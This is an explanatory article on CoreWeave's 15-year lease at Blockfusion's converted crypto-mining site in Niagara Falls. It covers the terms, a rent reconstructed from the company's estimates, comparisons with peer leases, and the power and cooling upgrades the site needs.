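# CoreWeave's lease at Blockfusion's Niagara Falls data center

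## The companies and the agreement in outline

On 16 September 2026, Blockfusion USA, Inc., which owns a crypto-mining data center in Niagara Falls, New York, announced that its subsidiary North East Data, LLC had signed a 15-year lease with CoreWeave, Inc., a company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. Blockfusion described the contract as an anchor lease, meaning the lease that lenders and investors rely on, signed with a site's first and largest tenant. Blockfusion has to rebuild and enlarge the site before CoreWeave can move in. On 1 December 2026, Blockfusion called off the merger that was to take it public and help pay for the work.

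News of the lease came from the landlord's side. dpa-AFX's *Blockfusion USA Subsidiary Signs 15-year Lease With CoreWeave* (2026) attributes it to Blockfusion itself. ServerNews' *CoreWeave стала клиентом оператора криптомайнинговых ЦОД Blockfusion в Ниагара-Фолс* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a report in the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, attributes it to Blue Acquisition Corp., the listed company Blockfusion was then trying to merge with. Holloway's *CoreWeave Signs 15-Year Niagara Falls Lease With Blockfusion* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that CoreWeave had not yet confirmed the deal. The ServerNews article, published five days later, still relied on Blue's account. If CoreWeave has since confirmed the lease, the confirmation is most likely in its press releases or its quarterly report for July to September 2026.

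CoreWeave's silence on the day the deal was announced is probably weak evidence about whether a lease exists. CoreWeave does announce some of its agreements. In June 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was taking space from Conapto, a data center company in Sweden. But landlords often go first, as Applied Digital (2025) did with CoreWeave's leases in North Dakota, because a large tenant matters more to them than one more building matters to CoreWeave. Blue's shares also traded on Nasdaq, so inventing a signed contract would have exposed it to shareholder lawsuits. There is more reason for caution about the details, because Blockfusion and Blue were courting investors when they described the deal and had every interest in making it look large and firm. An announcement from CoreWeave would have been a check on their description. When the Canadian landlord eStruxture named CoreWeave as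 anchor tenant of a building in Alberta in May 2026, it at least included CoreWeave's press contact and description of itself, which suggests that CoreWeave had seen the text.

### Who the parties are

Blockfusion is a small company with one known site, at 5380 Frontier Avenue. Alex Martini-Lo Manto and Kant Trivedi founded the company in 2019 and were its chief executive and chief operating officer in November 2025, according to that month's merger announcement, as reproduced on Webull. Data Center Map's *Blockfusion Niagara Falls* describes the site as a former coal-burning power plant that changed hands in 2019 and became a crypto mine.

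Crypto miners maintain the records of currencies such as bitcoin. Their computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the shared ledger and receives new coins as a reward. Since the machines do almost nothing but guess, a miner's main running cost is electricity. Miners that last tend to have large grid connections and cheap power, which AI companies now want too.

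Blockfusion already had some experience as a landlord. The Energy Mag's *Blockfusion Touts Up to $5.4B From AI Lease as SPAC Deal Advances* (2026) describes the site as a place for mining and for mining "colocation", in which customers keep their own machines in someone else's building. One customer was Bit Digital, a listed bitcoin miner, which disclosed in October 2022 that the city had ordered a halt to mining there. Hosting computers for AI is harder, and Blockfusion has been fairly open about being new to it. In the June 2026 press release, preserved in Benzinga's *Blockfusion, Blue Acquisition Announce Strategic And Financing Updates* (2026), the company called itself a developer "transitioning to become an operator" of such infrastructure.

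Blockfusion owns and runs the Niagara Falls property through a subsidiary, North East Data, LLC, whose name is also used for the campus. The subsidiary is a separate legal person and is strictly the landlord, so CoreWeave's contract is, at least in the first place, with it and not with the parent that issues the press releases. Property developers commonly use this structure, which lets a bank lend to the subsidiary alone and take the building and the rent as security. The June release suggests a similar purpose here, since the proposed lease was to contain mechanisms supporting "project-level debt capacity", meaning borrowing by the project and not by the whole group.

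CoreWeave, by far the larger company, was founded in 2017 and has traded on Nasdaq since March 2025. The industry calls it a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips and the computing built on them, whereas older cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell a wider range of services, including storage and databases. ServerNews lists OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Meta among its main customers. Even a company with its own cloud, such as Microsoft, can run short of chips or of buildings to put them in.

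CoreWeave builds some data centers but leases most of its space, from more than a dozen landlords in North America by ServerNews' count. Several of these landlords came from the crypto industry, including Core Scientific (which CoreWeave nearly bought), Galaxy Digital and Applied Digital. Shih, an analyst at Structure Research, says neoclouds go where they can find land and energy, and crypto companies have both. He cites the neocloud Fluidstack, which leased hundreds of megawatts from the miner TeraWulf in upstate New York and another 168 MW from Cipher Mining in Texas. The Niagara Falls lease is therefore an ordinary deal of its type, though its first phase is fairly small compared with these others.

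### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant brings

ServerNews calls CoreWeave the "client", Datacenter Dynamics calls it the "customer", and the June press release calls it the "offtaker", an energy-industry term for someone who commits in advance to buy what a plant will produce. All three terms mean that CoreWeave is the tenant. Neither company is buying computing from the other.

In a lease of this type, the landlord supplies the land, the building, the grid connection, the transformers and switchgear that deliver power at a usable voltage, backup power, and the cooling plant. CoreWeave, as the tenant, brings in the customers and supplies racks (tall cabinets of servers) filled with graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, along with the network that connects them and the software that lets outsiders use them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, which represented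 the landlord in the North Dakota leases, describes the same division, in which Applied Digital owns the campus and CoreWeave will install its hardware there.

AI developers pay CoreWeave to use its chips, and CoreWeave pays North East Data for a powered and cooled place to keep them. If the building is late, CoreWeave may have chips it cannot switch on and customers it cannot serve. If CoreWeave fails or leaves, North East Data has to find another tenant for an expensive building made for one kind of machine.

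### Measuring a data center in megawatts

Landlords lease data centers by the megawatt (MW), rather than by the square foot as they do offices and warehouses, because the power supply usually limits how many chips a building can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which a site can draw electricity, not the total it uses over a month or a year. Blockfusion told investors that the rebuilt site would support racks of up to 200 kilowatts each, according to The Energy Mag. At that density, the 85 MW first phase in the June proposal would power 425 racks.

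Press reports often give a data center's capacity without saying whether they mean critical IT capacity or gross capacity. Critical IT capacity is the electrical power available to the computers themselves. Gross capacity is all the power the site can draw from the grid, including power used for cooling and lost in the equipment. Structure Research's *CoreWeave leases triple-digit MW data centre capacity from Galaxy Digital* (2025) gives 133 MW of critical IT load for CoreWeave's lease in western Texas and 200 MW for the substation that supplies it, about 1.5 times as much. Hut 8 (2026), another company that moved from mining into AI data centers, reported 949 MW of contracted IT capacity and 1,330 MW of utility capacity, a ratio of about 1.4. Some of the difference is probably spare margin rather than cooling or losses.

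The 85 MW and 300 MW figures for Niagara Falls in the June release are critical IT capacity. If Blockfusion needs a margin like Galaxy's or Hut 8's, supplying 85 MW to the computers would take about 120 to 130 MW from the grid. This is a rough estimate, and efficient cooling in a cool climate might lower it. In November 2025 Blockfusion gave the site's energized capacity, the power it can already draw, as 46 MW. The Energy Mag put the facility at 50 MW the following July. Neither specified whether its figure was gross or critical capacity, but the two are probably close for a mine, which needs little more than fans. Either way, the site would need considerably more power than it has today before CoreWeave could fill even the first phase.

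### The sequence of events

The lease was one step in a longer plan, and the main dates are these:

- **19 November 2025.** Blockfusion and Blue Acquisition Corp. signed a merger agreement. Blue was a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises cash in order to merge with a private business and so make it public. Winston & Strawn's *Blockfusion Enters into Business Combination with Blue Acquisition Corp* (2025), a notice from Blockfusion's lawyers, puts the value that the deal placed on Blockfusion's equity at about $450 million.

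- **30 June 2026.** Blockfusion announced a letter of intent, a statement of proposed terms that mostly does not bind the parties, with "a leading AI customer" that it did not name. The customer would take up to 300 MW of critical IT capacity, 85 MW of it on a take-or-pay basis, meaning that it would owe payment whether or not it used the capacity.

- **16 September 2026.** Blockfusion announced that North East Data had signed the lease with CoreWeave.

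- **1 December 2026.** Blockfusion gave Blue written notice ending the merger agreement, the day after the deadline for completing it.

CoreWeave was very likely the unnamed customer in the June letter. ServerNews treats the letter and the lease as stages of one deal, and both run for 15 years with two five-year extension options. Other figures may not have carried over to the lease. The 85 MW, the 300 MW and the revenue estimates of several billion dollars all date from June, when Blockfusion presented them as subject to a final lease, and September articles repeat them as background to the signing. They are better evidence of what the two sides were discussing than of what CoreWeave signed.

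secwatch.observer's *Blockfusion terminates SPAC merger with Blue Acquisition Corp* (2026) is an automatic summary of the termination notice that Blockfusion filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 December. The two companies had amended the merger agreement six times, the last time on 21 September, five days after the lease announcement. Older filings, such as the March 2026 text that Equibles reproduces, also use the name Blockfusion Data Centers, Inc., and the June release uses Blockfusion Digital Infrastructure, Inc. Both names refer to the listed company that was to result from the merger.

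The merger agreement was between Blockfusion and Blue, while the lease is between North East Data and CoreWeave, so ending the merger agreement does not by itself end the lease. Several side agreements ended with the merger agreement, including insiders' promises not to sell their shares for a time, but secwatch.observer does not list the lease among them. CoreWeave may still have rights under the lease if the landlord cannot raise the money to build.

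## What the lease commits each side to

The lease CoreWeave signed has the length and extension options proposed in June, according to ServerNews, but its capacity and rent are unconfirmed. The best guide to both is still the June press release, in which Blockfusion (2026) estimated that the guaranteed 85 MW would bring in about $2.8 billion over the first 15 years.

### From the letter of intent to the lease

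Only the provisions on confidentiality, exclusivity and governing law were binding in the June letter of intent, so the customer had no duty to rent anything until it signed a lease. The confidentiality provision probably explains why Blockfusion did not name its customer. Exclusivity provisions usually stop one or both parties from negotiating the same deal with anyone else for a while, so Blockfusion may have been unable to offer the campus to CoreWeave's competitors over the summer.

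| Term | June 2026 letter of intent | September 2026 lease |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mostly non-binding | Binding, by Blockfusion's account |
| Tenant | Unnamed | CoreWeave |
| Initial term | 15 years for each phase | 15 years |
| Extensions | Two of five years each | Two of five years each |
| Total capacity | Up to 300 MW critical IT | Unconfirmed |
| Guaranteed capacity | 85 MW critical IT, take-or-pay, in tranches | Unconfirmed |
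| Rent | No rate; Blockfusion estimated $2.8 billion over 15 years | Unconfirmed |
| Delivery | Blockfusion forecast the first 25 MW in 2027 and a full year's billing for all 85 MW in 2029 | Unconfirmed |
| Penalties, guarantees, rights to terminate | No details | Unconfirmed |

A tranche is a portion of the capacity that the landlord finishes and hands over separately. On the schedule that The Energy Mag took from Blockfusion's investor materials, the landlord would have to have the last tranche ready by about the end of 2028. Each phase was to have its own 15-year term, so the terms would expire at different times, from 2042 onward.

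It is unclear how much capacity CoreWeave has signed for. The letter called for definitive lease agreements "for each tranche", including the design and the work required, but Blockfusion announced only one lease in September. That lease may cover all 85 MW, with each tranche detailed in an attached schedule, or only the first tranche, with later contracts for the rest. If CoreWeave has signed for only the first 25 MW, the contract is worth about $820 million at the June rent, less than a third of the $2.8 billion reported in most coverage.

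The full 85 MW is probably still the better guess. In June, Blockfusion used the term "anchor lease" for the whole guaranteed block, and it used the term again in September. Investors were also to buy $175 million of notes only if the anchor lease described in the letter was in place, and a 25 MW lease would not have fit that description well. But landlords normally give both megawatts and dollars when they announce a signing. AIwire's *Applied Digital and CoreWeave Ink 15-Year Deal* (2025) reproduces an announcement in which Applied Digital put its first two CoreWeave leases at 250 MW and about $7 billion. ServerNews' reliance on June figures suggests that Blockfusion did not issue new ones in September, although good numbers would have helped it persuade investors to back the merger. CoreWeave may have insisted on keeping them private. If Blockfusion has filed the lease with the Securities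 and Exchange Commission, the filing would settle the matter, though companies often black out the rent in the public copy.

The 300 MW figure is much less firm. In June, Blockfusion wrote that the customer "would commit to up to 300 MW", but attached the payment guarantee to only 85 MW. It did not explain the commitment to the other 215 MW. CoreWeave might have a right to take the space if Blockfusion builds it, a right to match another tenant's offer, or a duty to take it once certain conditions are met. A bank would probably lend only against the last of these. Blockfusion also did not yet own the land for the larger campus. Until more is known, it seems safest to treat the 215 MW as room for expansion and count no revenue from it.

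CoreWeave can extend the lease for five years after the first 15, and then for five more, but it doesn't have to. Blockfusion must keep the building available in case CoreWeave extends, and cannot count on the income from those extra years.

### Working out the rent

Blockfusion has not published a rent, but its revenue estimates contain enough information to reconstruct one. The results below are inference from the June figures, and they describe the signed lease only to the extent that its terms match the letter. The average is simple to work out:

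- $2.8 billion ÷ 15 years ≈ $187 million a year.
- $187 million ÷ 85 MW ≈ $2.2 million per MW a year.
- $2.2 million ÷ 1,000 kilowatts ÷ 12 months ≈ $183 per kilowatt a month, the unit in which data center landlords usually quote rents.

Blockfusion also estimated revenue of about $5.4 billion over 25 years if CoreWeave used both options. A constant rent would bring in $4.7 billion over that period, so Blockfusion must have assumed that the rent would rise. The ten extra years account for $2.6 billion, or $260 million a year, 39% more than the average for the first 15.

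Commercial leases often have an escalator, a fixed percentage by which the rent goes up each year. Suppose that the rent is R in the first year and grows at a rate g. The total over n years is then R × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) ÷ g. Dividing the 25-year total by the 15-year total removes R and leaves one unknown:

((1 + g)²⁵ − 1) ÷ ((1 + g)¹⁵ − 1) = 5.4 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 1.93

Blockfusion's two totals fit a rent that rises about 2.7% a year. At that rate, the first-year rent would be about $154 million, or $1.8 million per MW ($151 per kilowatt a month), and the fifteenth-year rent would be about $2.6 million per MW. Because Blockfusion rounded both totals, the annual increase could be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.2%, and the first-year rent from $1.7 million to $1.9 million per MW.

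The two totals fit a steadily rising rent, but they also fit a flat rent for 15 years followed by one large increase at the first extension. A forecast by Blockfusion's management, reported by The Energy Mag, favors the steady rise. It puts net revenue for 2029 at about $150 million, and rent in the first full year would be about $154 million with a steady rise or $187 million with a flat rent. The forecast shows what Blockfusion assumed, not what the contract says, since the forecast and both totals presumably come from the same financial model. "Net revenue" may also exclude some of what CoreWeave pays. Still, an escalator of just under 3% would be unremarkable. secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), a summary of a securities filing, gives 3.0% for a lease that Hut 8 signed in December.

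The $5.4 billion estimate deserves less weight than the $2.8 billion one because the additional $2.6 billion depends on CoreWeave extending the lease. CoreWeave will extend if the rent looks cheap in the 2040s and will be tempted to leave or renegotiate if it looks expensive, so Blockfusion will keep the tenant mainly when it could have charged another one more. The cost of moving thousands of servers gives CoreWeave some reason to stay. The extension payments are also so distant that, at a discount rate of 10% a year, they would be worth only about $370 million on the day the rent starts, even if CoreWeave were certain to stay.

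### How the rent compares with other leases

Several companies have published enough about similar leases to divide the commitments in the same way. Applied Digital's leases with CoreWeave in North Dakota grew to 400 MW and about $11 billion. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), from the law firm that advised the tenant, covers TeraWulf's leases in western New York, the closest of these to Niagara Falls. The bitcoin miner CleanSpark leased out a site in Georgia, as reported in The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease* (2026). The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* covers a May 2026 deal in Texas, and Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026) covers a neocloud's lease there from the developer Fermi America. The latest is the $7.2 billion lease that Hut 8 (2026) announced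 on 1 December.

| Landlord and tenant | Capacity | Initial term | Revenue over that term | Average per MW a year | Average per kW a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockfusion and CoreWeave (June estimate) | 85 MW critical IT | 15 years | $2.8 billion | $2.20 million | $183 |
| Applied Digital and CoreWeave | 400 MW critical IT | 15 years | $11 billion | $1.83 million | $153 |
| TeraWulf and Fluidstack | Over 360 MW critical IT | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $1.86 million | $155 |
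| Hut 8 and unnamed tenant (May 2026) | 352 MW critical IT | 15 years | $9.8 billion | $1.86 million | $155 |
| CleanSpark and unnamed tenant | 175 MW, type unclear | 20 years | $6.6 billion | $1.89 million | $157 |
| Fermi America and TensorWave | 222 MW gross | 15 years | $6.5 billion | $1.95 million | $163 |
| Hut 8 and unnamed tenant (December 2026) | About 200 MW gross | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.00 million | $167 |

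Blockfusion's lease has the highest average rent in the table, 18% to 20% above the three other leases known to be measured in critical IT megawatts. But the averages are a poor guide to who is paying more, because the ranking changes when the leases are compared on similar terms. The higher average may reflect the project's small size, which leaves fewer megawatts over which to spread fixed costs, or the value to CoreWeave of a site that already has some power. Blockfusion's figure may also be optimistic, since the company produced it while trying to attract investors.

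Mixing gross and critical megawatts distorts the rent comparison most. The 200 MW in Hut 8's December lease is a gross figure. At the gross-to-critical ratio of about 1.4 in Hut 8's earlier contracts, the new lease would supply about 143 MW to the computers, and the average rent would be $2.8 million per critical megawatt instead of $2.0 million per gross megawatt. The same conversion puts TensorWave's rent at about $2.7 million. Both would be well above the estimate for Niagara Falls. These conversions are rough because the ratio varies between sites, but even a ratio of 1.2 would put both rents above $2.3 million.

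Escalators raise the rent each year, so a longer lease can have a higher average rent even if it starts lower. CleanSpark's average is slightly higher than TeraWulf's, for example, but its lease is twice as long. If the rent in both rose by 3% a year, TeraWulf's tenant would start at about $1.6 million per MW and CleanSpark's at about $1.4 million. The starting rent matters more than the average to a landlord that has to start repaying a construction loan soon after the building opens.

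Leases also differ in what the rent covers. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, and data center tenants commonly pay for their own electricity too. The CleanSpark lease and Hut 8's December lease are both triple-net. Hut 8 expects its property to earn an average of $400 million a year after running costs. The rent of $7.2 billion over 18 years also averages $400 million a year, so the tenant must be paying almost all of those costs.

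Blockfusion's management expected about $100 million of its $150 million in 2029 net revenue to remain as EBITDA, which is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The other $50 million could be staff, maintenance and head-office costs, or it could be mostly electricity. Running 85 MW of computers continuously for a year uses about 745 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $45 million at Blockfusion's stated price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling.

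If Blockfusion has to buy CoreWeave's electricity out of the rent, about $500,000 of the $2.2 million per MW goes on power and only $1.7 million pays for the building. Niagara Falls would then be cheaper than any of the other leases measured in critical IT megawatts, assuming those tenants pay for their own power. Blockfusion would also lose money whenever electricity prices rose faster than the rent. But CoreWeave may pay for its power separately, since hosting companies sometimes use "net revenue" to mean revenue after they have passed the power bill on to customers. Blockfusion has not published enough to show who pays.

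Landlords also differ in how much they build for their tenants. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes landlords that provide neoclouds with a "powered shell". In the property trade, the term often means a building without the internal power distribution and cooling that servers need, so the tenant has to buy them. Fermi America is supplying TensorWave with a turnkey facility, which is ready for servers. Blockfusion's construction estimate of about $10.5 million per MW suggests that it also planned to deliver finished halls, and a tenant should expect to pay more for those than for a shell.

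A rent of $2.2 million per MW looks believable for 2026. It is much less certain how much capacity CoreWeave has signed for and whether Blockfusion can deliver it, and the $2.8 billion depends on both.

### When CoreWeave has to pay

Take-or-pay contracts come from the energy business, where a gas buyer might agree to pay for a minimum volume each year even if it used less, so that the seller could borrow to build a pipeline. The guarantee in the June letter would serve the same purpose for the Niagara Falls data center, but it would protect well against only one kind of risk and poorly against others.

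The rent commitment protects Blockfusion best if CoreWeave just doesn't need the space. If demand for AI computing fell in 2030 and CoreWeave left half the halls empty, it would still owe rent on all 85 MW, about $158 million that year assuming the rent rises steadily. It would save only on unused electricity, and only if it pays for power separately. CoreWeave would probably look for another company to take over some of the space, but whether it would need Blockfusion's permission is undisclosed.

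The take-or-pay clause requires CoreWeave to pay for capacity even if it does not use it, just as an office tenant owes rent on empty rooms. Some data center customers instead pay partly by consumption or add capacity only as they need it, which the clause rules out. Blockfusion also described the initial term as "firm", which probably means that CoreWeave cannot end the lease early just because its plans have changed. But Blockfusion's revenue estimate assumed "no early termination", so CoreWeave may be able to leave in other circumstances.

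If CoreWeave became insolvent, the guarantee would be worth far less. A company in bankruptcy in the United States can choose which leases to keep. To keep the Niagara Falls lease, CoreWeave would have to make up any missed rent and go on paying. It would probably do so if the halls were full of paying customers. If they were empty, or if rents elsewhere had fallen, it could reject the lease and hand back the building.

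If CoreWeave rejected the lease in bankruptcy, the Bankruptcy Code's rule for real estate leases would limit Blockfusion's claim for future rent to one year's worth or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and never more than three years' worth. Blockfusion could also claim any rent already overdue. If the rejection came just after CoreWeave had taken all 85 MW, the limit would be about $350 million or $420 million, depending on whether the court applied the 15% to the remaining time or to the remaining rent, which courts have disagreed about. Blockfusion would also have to share whatever money was left with CoreWeave's other unsecured creditors, and might collect only part of its claim. It could rent the building to someone else, but a new tenant would be harder to find during a wave of neocloud failures.

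Landlords can reduce this risk by getting a guarantee from a company richer than the tenant. In TeraWulf's case, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, according to Cooley, or nearly half of the rent for the initial term. Blockfusion mentioned no such guarantor in June. It mentioned "contractual mechanisms designed to support financing", which might include a deposit or a bank's letter of credit, but gave no details. dpa-AFX names the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., as the tenant, which helps a little because CoreWeave could have let a subsidiary with few assets fail and carried on with the rest of its business. How much protection Blockfusion needs depends on CoreWeave's finances.

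Take-or-pay does not protect Blockfusion if it delivers late. A tenant normally starts paying when the landlord hands over finished, tested capacity, so CoreWeave would owe no rent on a hall until then. Each month of delay would cost Blockfusion about $4 million in rent for the first 25 MW, or about $13 million for all 85 MW. Because each phase was to have its own 15-year term, a delay might postpone this income without reducing the total, but Blockfusion would have to pay interest on its construction loans in the meantime.

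Data center leases often give the tenant a period of free rent for each day the landlord is late, and let the tenant cancel if the landlord misses a final deadline. Nobody has disclosed whether the Niagara Falls lease has such terms. CoreWeave would want more than free rent, since it may already have bought the chips and promised them to customers. A right to cancel would also let it sign a cheaper lease elsewhere if rents had fallen by the deadline, or wait for the building at the old rent if they had risen.

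A right to damages might be worth less, because the landlord is North East Data, a Blockfusion subsidiary whose main asset is probably the site. Unless Blockfusion guaranteed its subsidiary's work, CoreWeave could win a lawsuit over a missed deadline and have little to collect except the partly converted crypto mine, on which a construction lender would probably have first claim.

Of the three cases, late delivery is the most pressing. CoreWeave can leave halls empty or stop paying for them only after Blockfusion has built them. The notes that were to help pay for the first stage depended on both the merger and the lease. With the merger over, Blockfusion has to find other money before it can hand over a first tranche in 2027. Until it hands over that tranche, CoreWeave probably owes little or no rent, whatever capacity it signed for.

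## Turning a mining site into an AI data center

Blockfusion's grid connection at Niagara Falls is probably big enough for the first 25 MW that it planned to deliver in 2027, but far too small for the full 85 MW, so the later tranches need a larger connection and probably more land. Blockfusion also has to rebuild almost everything else on the site, because a bitcoin mine and an AI data center have little in common besides high electricity use.

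### From power station to bitcoin mine

The site began as a coal-fired power station. Its operator modified it in 2007 to burn biomass and material made from old tires, then mothballed it in 2013, according to Global Energy Monitor's *North East Data LLC Niagara facility*, an entry in a public database of crypto mines. Closed power stations suit crypto miners because the lines and transformers that used to carry electricity out to the grid can carry it in with some changes. TeraWulf built a larger mine beside the closed Somerset coal plant, also in Niagara County.

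Blockfusion gave most of the site's capacity to one customer, Bit Digital. Winston & Strawn's *Blockfusion USA and Bit Digital Enter into a Mining Services Agreement* (2021) puts Bit Digital's share at 35 MW of the site's roughly 50 MW. On 10 May 2022, the substation that fed the mine exploded and caught fire, according to The Block's *Thousands of Bit Digital miners go offline after explosion, fire* (2022).

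Bit Digital (2022) told investors nine days later that the accident had cut power to about 2,515 of its bitcoin machines and 710 machines mining ether, another cryptocurrency. As far as the company knew, neither the building nor the machines had been materially damaged. It attributed the explosion to faulty equipment owned by the power utility, and said that it and Blockfusion would seek compensation. The filing also reported a 46.8% fall in Bit Digital's computing power, but this includes 1,580 machines at another company's site in North Tonawanda that had lost power for a different reason.

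Bit Digital hoped to restart within a few weeks, but Bit Digital (2022) reported in an October filing that power had come back only in September, about four months after the explosion. By then about 17% of its active fleet, or roughly 2,400 machines, was at Niagara Falls. The missing machines were probably the ones that mined ether, which became useless that September when Ethereum stopped using mining.

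The mine had little time to recover before the city ordered it to stop in early October. It was still idle in February 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *BlockFusion Renews Bid for Niagara Falls Bitcoin Mining Permit After Long Delay* (2025). Later that year, Blockfusion won approvals to reopen. The company therefore has only a short record of keeping other people's computers running here, and one piece of equipment it did not own caused the longest interruption for which it was not responsible. At the average rent implied by the June estimate, four months without power at a finished 85 MW site would put about $62 million of rent in dispute.

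### What Blockfusion can reuse

A bitcoin mining machine is a metal box, a little larger than a shoebox, that uses about 3.5 kilowatts and has its own fans. Miners stack the boxes on shelves in a shed, let outside air in through one wall and blow hot air out through another. The machines exchange very little data with the outside world. A power cut costs them only mining time, so miners rarely pay for backup power, and many switch off their machines when electricity is expensive.

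AI chips cost far more than mining machines and often work together. A company training a model may spread one calculation over thousands of chips, so losing power in part of the building can stop the whole job and force it to restart from the last saved copy. Chips that run models for users have to be available at all hours. CoreWeave's customers pay for that availability, so CoreWeave needs a building designed to provide it.

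| Part of the site | Typical bitcoin mine | Typical AI data center | Can the landlord reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | One feed | Ideally two separate feeds | Yes, though it may need enlarging |
| Transformers and switchgear | Few or no spares | Enough spares to allow for repairs | Partly |
| Building | Ventilated shed | Sealed hall with a strong floor | Rarely |
| Cooling | Fans and outside air | Liquid piped to the chips | No |
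| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and diesel generators | No |
| Data connection | Ordinary internet line | Several fiber routes | Rarely |

Cooling has to change the most. Blockfusion plans racks of up to 200 kilowatts, and a rack at that limit would give off as much heat as about 130 household space heaters. To remove that heat with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to push about 11 cubic meters through the rack every second. The front of the rack is only a little over one square meter, so the air would move at more than 30 kilometers an hour. Water holds far more heat than the same volume of air, so about 5 liters a second would remove the same heat while warming by only 10°C.

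Liquid cooling requires pipes to every rack, pumps, heat exchangers, and outdoor equipment that releases the heat into the air. A floor that held shelves of mining machines also may not be strong enough for AI racks. Nvidia's 2025 racks weigh about 1.4 metric tons each, and a denser rack full of liquid may weigh more.

The Energy Mag reports that Blockfusion wants to take the site from Tier 1 to Tier 3, grades set by the Uptime Institute, a data center standards organization. A Tier 1 site has a single path for power and cooling. A Tier 3 site has spare equipment and more than one path, so staff can take any component out of service for maintenance without turning off the computers. In an outage, batteries supply power for the seconds or minutes before the diesel generators take over. Blockfusion would need about 40 generators of 3 MW each, plus spares, to back up everything in the 85 MW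 phase.

Tier 3 would not fully protect CoreWeave from another accident like the one in 2022. Generators can cover an outage of a few hours or days, but running 100 MW on diesel burns about 170,000 gallons a day, which would be impractical for four months. A spare main transformer or a second feed from a different substation would help more. Blockfusion has described its plan in terms of tiers, racks and cooling, and it is unclear whether the plan includes either.

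Blockfusion can mainly reuse its grid connection, along with the land and perhaps some of the electrical equipment. Some landlords leave the old mine in place and build beside it. Applied Digital did this in Ellendale, North Dakota, where it put up new AI buildings next to its original 180 MW mining facility, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota*. Blockfusion has less room to do this on its current 5 acres. In September 2026 ServerNews wrote that Blockfusion was adapting the site for liquid-cooled AI equipment, but did not describe any finished work.

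### How much power the campus needs

The 25, 85 and 300 MW figures are all critical IT capacity. Galaxy Digital's site in Texas has about 1.5 times as much gross capacity as critical capacity. CleanSpark's Georgia site has 250 MW for the 175 MW it leased out, a ratio of 1.43 if the 175 MW is critical capacity. Applying both ratios to Niagara Falls gives these estimates:

| Stage of the June plan | Critical IT capacity | Gross capacity needed |
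|---|---|---|
| First tranche | 25 MW | 36 to 38 MW |
| Guaranteed block | 85 MW | 121 to 128 MW |
| Full campus | 300 MW | 429 to 451 MW |

The 46 to 50 MW already energized would cover the first tranche, with about 8 to 14 MW left over for mining or other uses. If Blockfusion shut the mine, it could supply at most 31 to 35 MW of AI computing, at the same ratios, before it needed a larger connection. It would be about 70 to 80 MW short for the guaranteed block.

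These ratios overstate the electricity that a site uses on an average day. A good liquid-cooled building might use 20% more power than its computers, and the rest of the margin covers hot afternoons, equipment losses and future changes, so Blockfusion might need a smaller margin than Galaxy has. But even at a ratio of 1.2, the 85 MW block would need 102 MW, about twice what the site has now.

### Applying for a larger connection

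North East Data has asked for much more power than the first phase requires. A May 2026 report to the New York State Reliability Council, NYSRC (2026), lists the company's request for 500 MW, dated 29 August 2025, with a proposed start in May 2027. The new load would connect to National Grid's 230-kilovolt transmission lines 77 and 78. At the ratios above, 500 MW would support 330 to 350 MW of critical capacity, which is consistent with Blockfusion's figure of "in excess of 300 MW".

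A project in the queue is not guaranteed power. NYISO, the operator of New York's grid, first studies how the load would affect the system. NYISO (2025) describes the results as informational and non-binding. The developer may then ask the utility for a facilities study, which determines what new equipment the grid needs. The developer and the utility agree on the cost and timing of that work in an interconnection agreement. Until they sign one, the May 2027 date is only the developer's proposal.

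Joining the queue also costs little for a project of this size. The study deposit is $150,000, and the developer gets back whatever the study does not use, according to a guide from NYISO (2025). National Grid later asks for about 10% of the total project cost before it begins engineering and design. That payment would be better evidence that North East Data means to build, but whether the company has made it is undisclosed. Infrasure's *North East Data LLC Data Center (NYISO-1741)* showed no signed interconnection agreement about nine months after the request, but it is weak evidence because it is an automatically generated summary and mislabels the data center as a power plant.

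The record of other applicants is discouraging. New York's market monitor, NYISO MMU (2026), counted more than 12,000 MW of large projects waiting to draw power from the grid in March 2026. Only about 500 MW of such projects, mostly crypto mines, had started up in the previous decade, which is as much as North East Data alone has requested. At least five projects in the NYSRC list had passed their proposed start dates but were still in the queue at the end of March, including one that was due to start in December 2024.

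North East Data also faces local competition. Nine requests in the same grid zone total 2,090 MW, although some may be alternative versions of one project. One is for a 300 MW campus in neighboring Erie County that would connect to line 78, and its developer applied seven months before North East Data. If both projects go ahead, North East Data may have to wait for more upgrades or pay for them.

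Blockfusion could first ask for a smaller increase, enough for the 85 MW block, but that would probably not avoid the NYISO study. National Grid sends any increase above 10 MW to NYISO if the customer connects at 115 kilovolts or more, and a former power station of this size probably does. Below that voltage, the threshold is 80 MW. Large transformers could also delay the project, since they often take more than two years to arrive.

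### The land for expansion

Blockfusion planned to buy neighboring parcels that would enlarge the campus from about 5 acres to about 40. In June 2026 it had an exclusivity agreement with the landowner and described the purchase negotiations as "advanced". The planned notes would have required it to sign purchase agreements first.

The first tranche probably fits on the land Blockfusion already has. Blockfusion plans to put 300 MW on 40 acres, or 7.5 MW per acre. At that density, 25 MW would take up a little over 3 acres and 85 MW about 11. Generators, transformers, cooling equipment and access roads take up most of that space, while all 425 racks would easily fit in a large supermarket. Blockfusion could build more densely, or upward, but 85 MW on 5 acres would be more than twice as dense as it plans for the campus.

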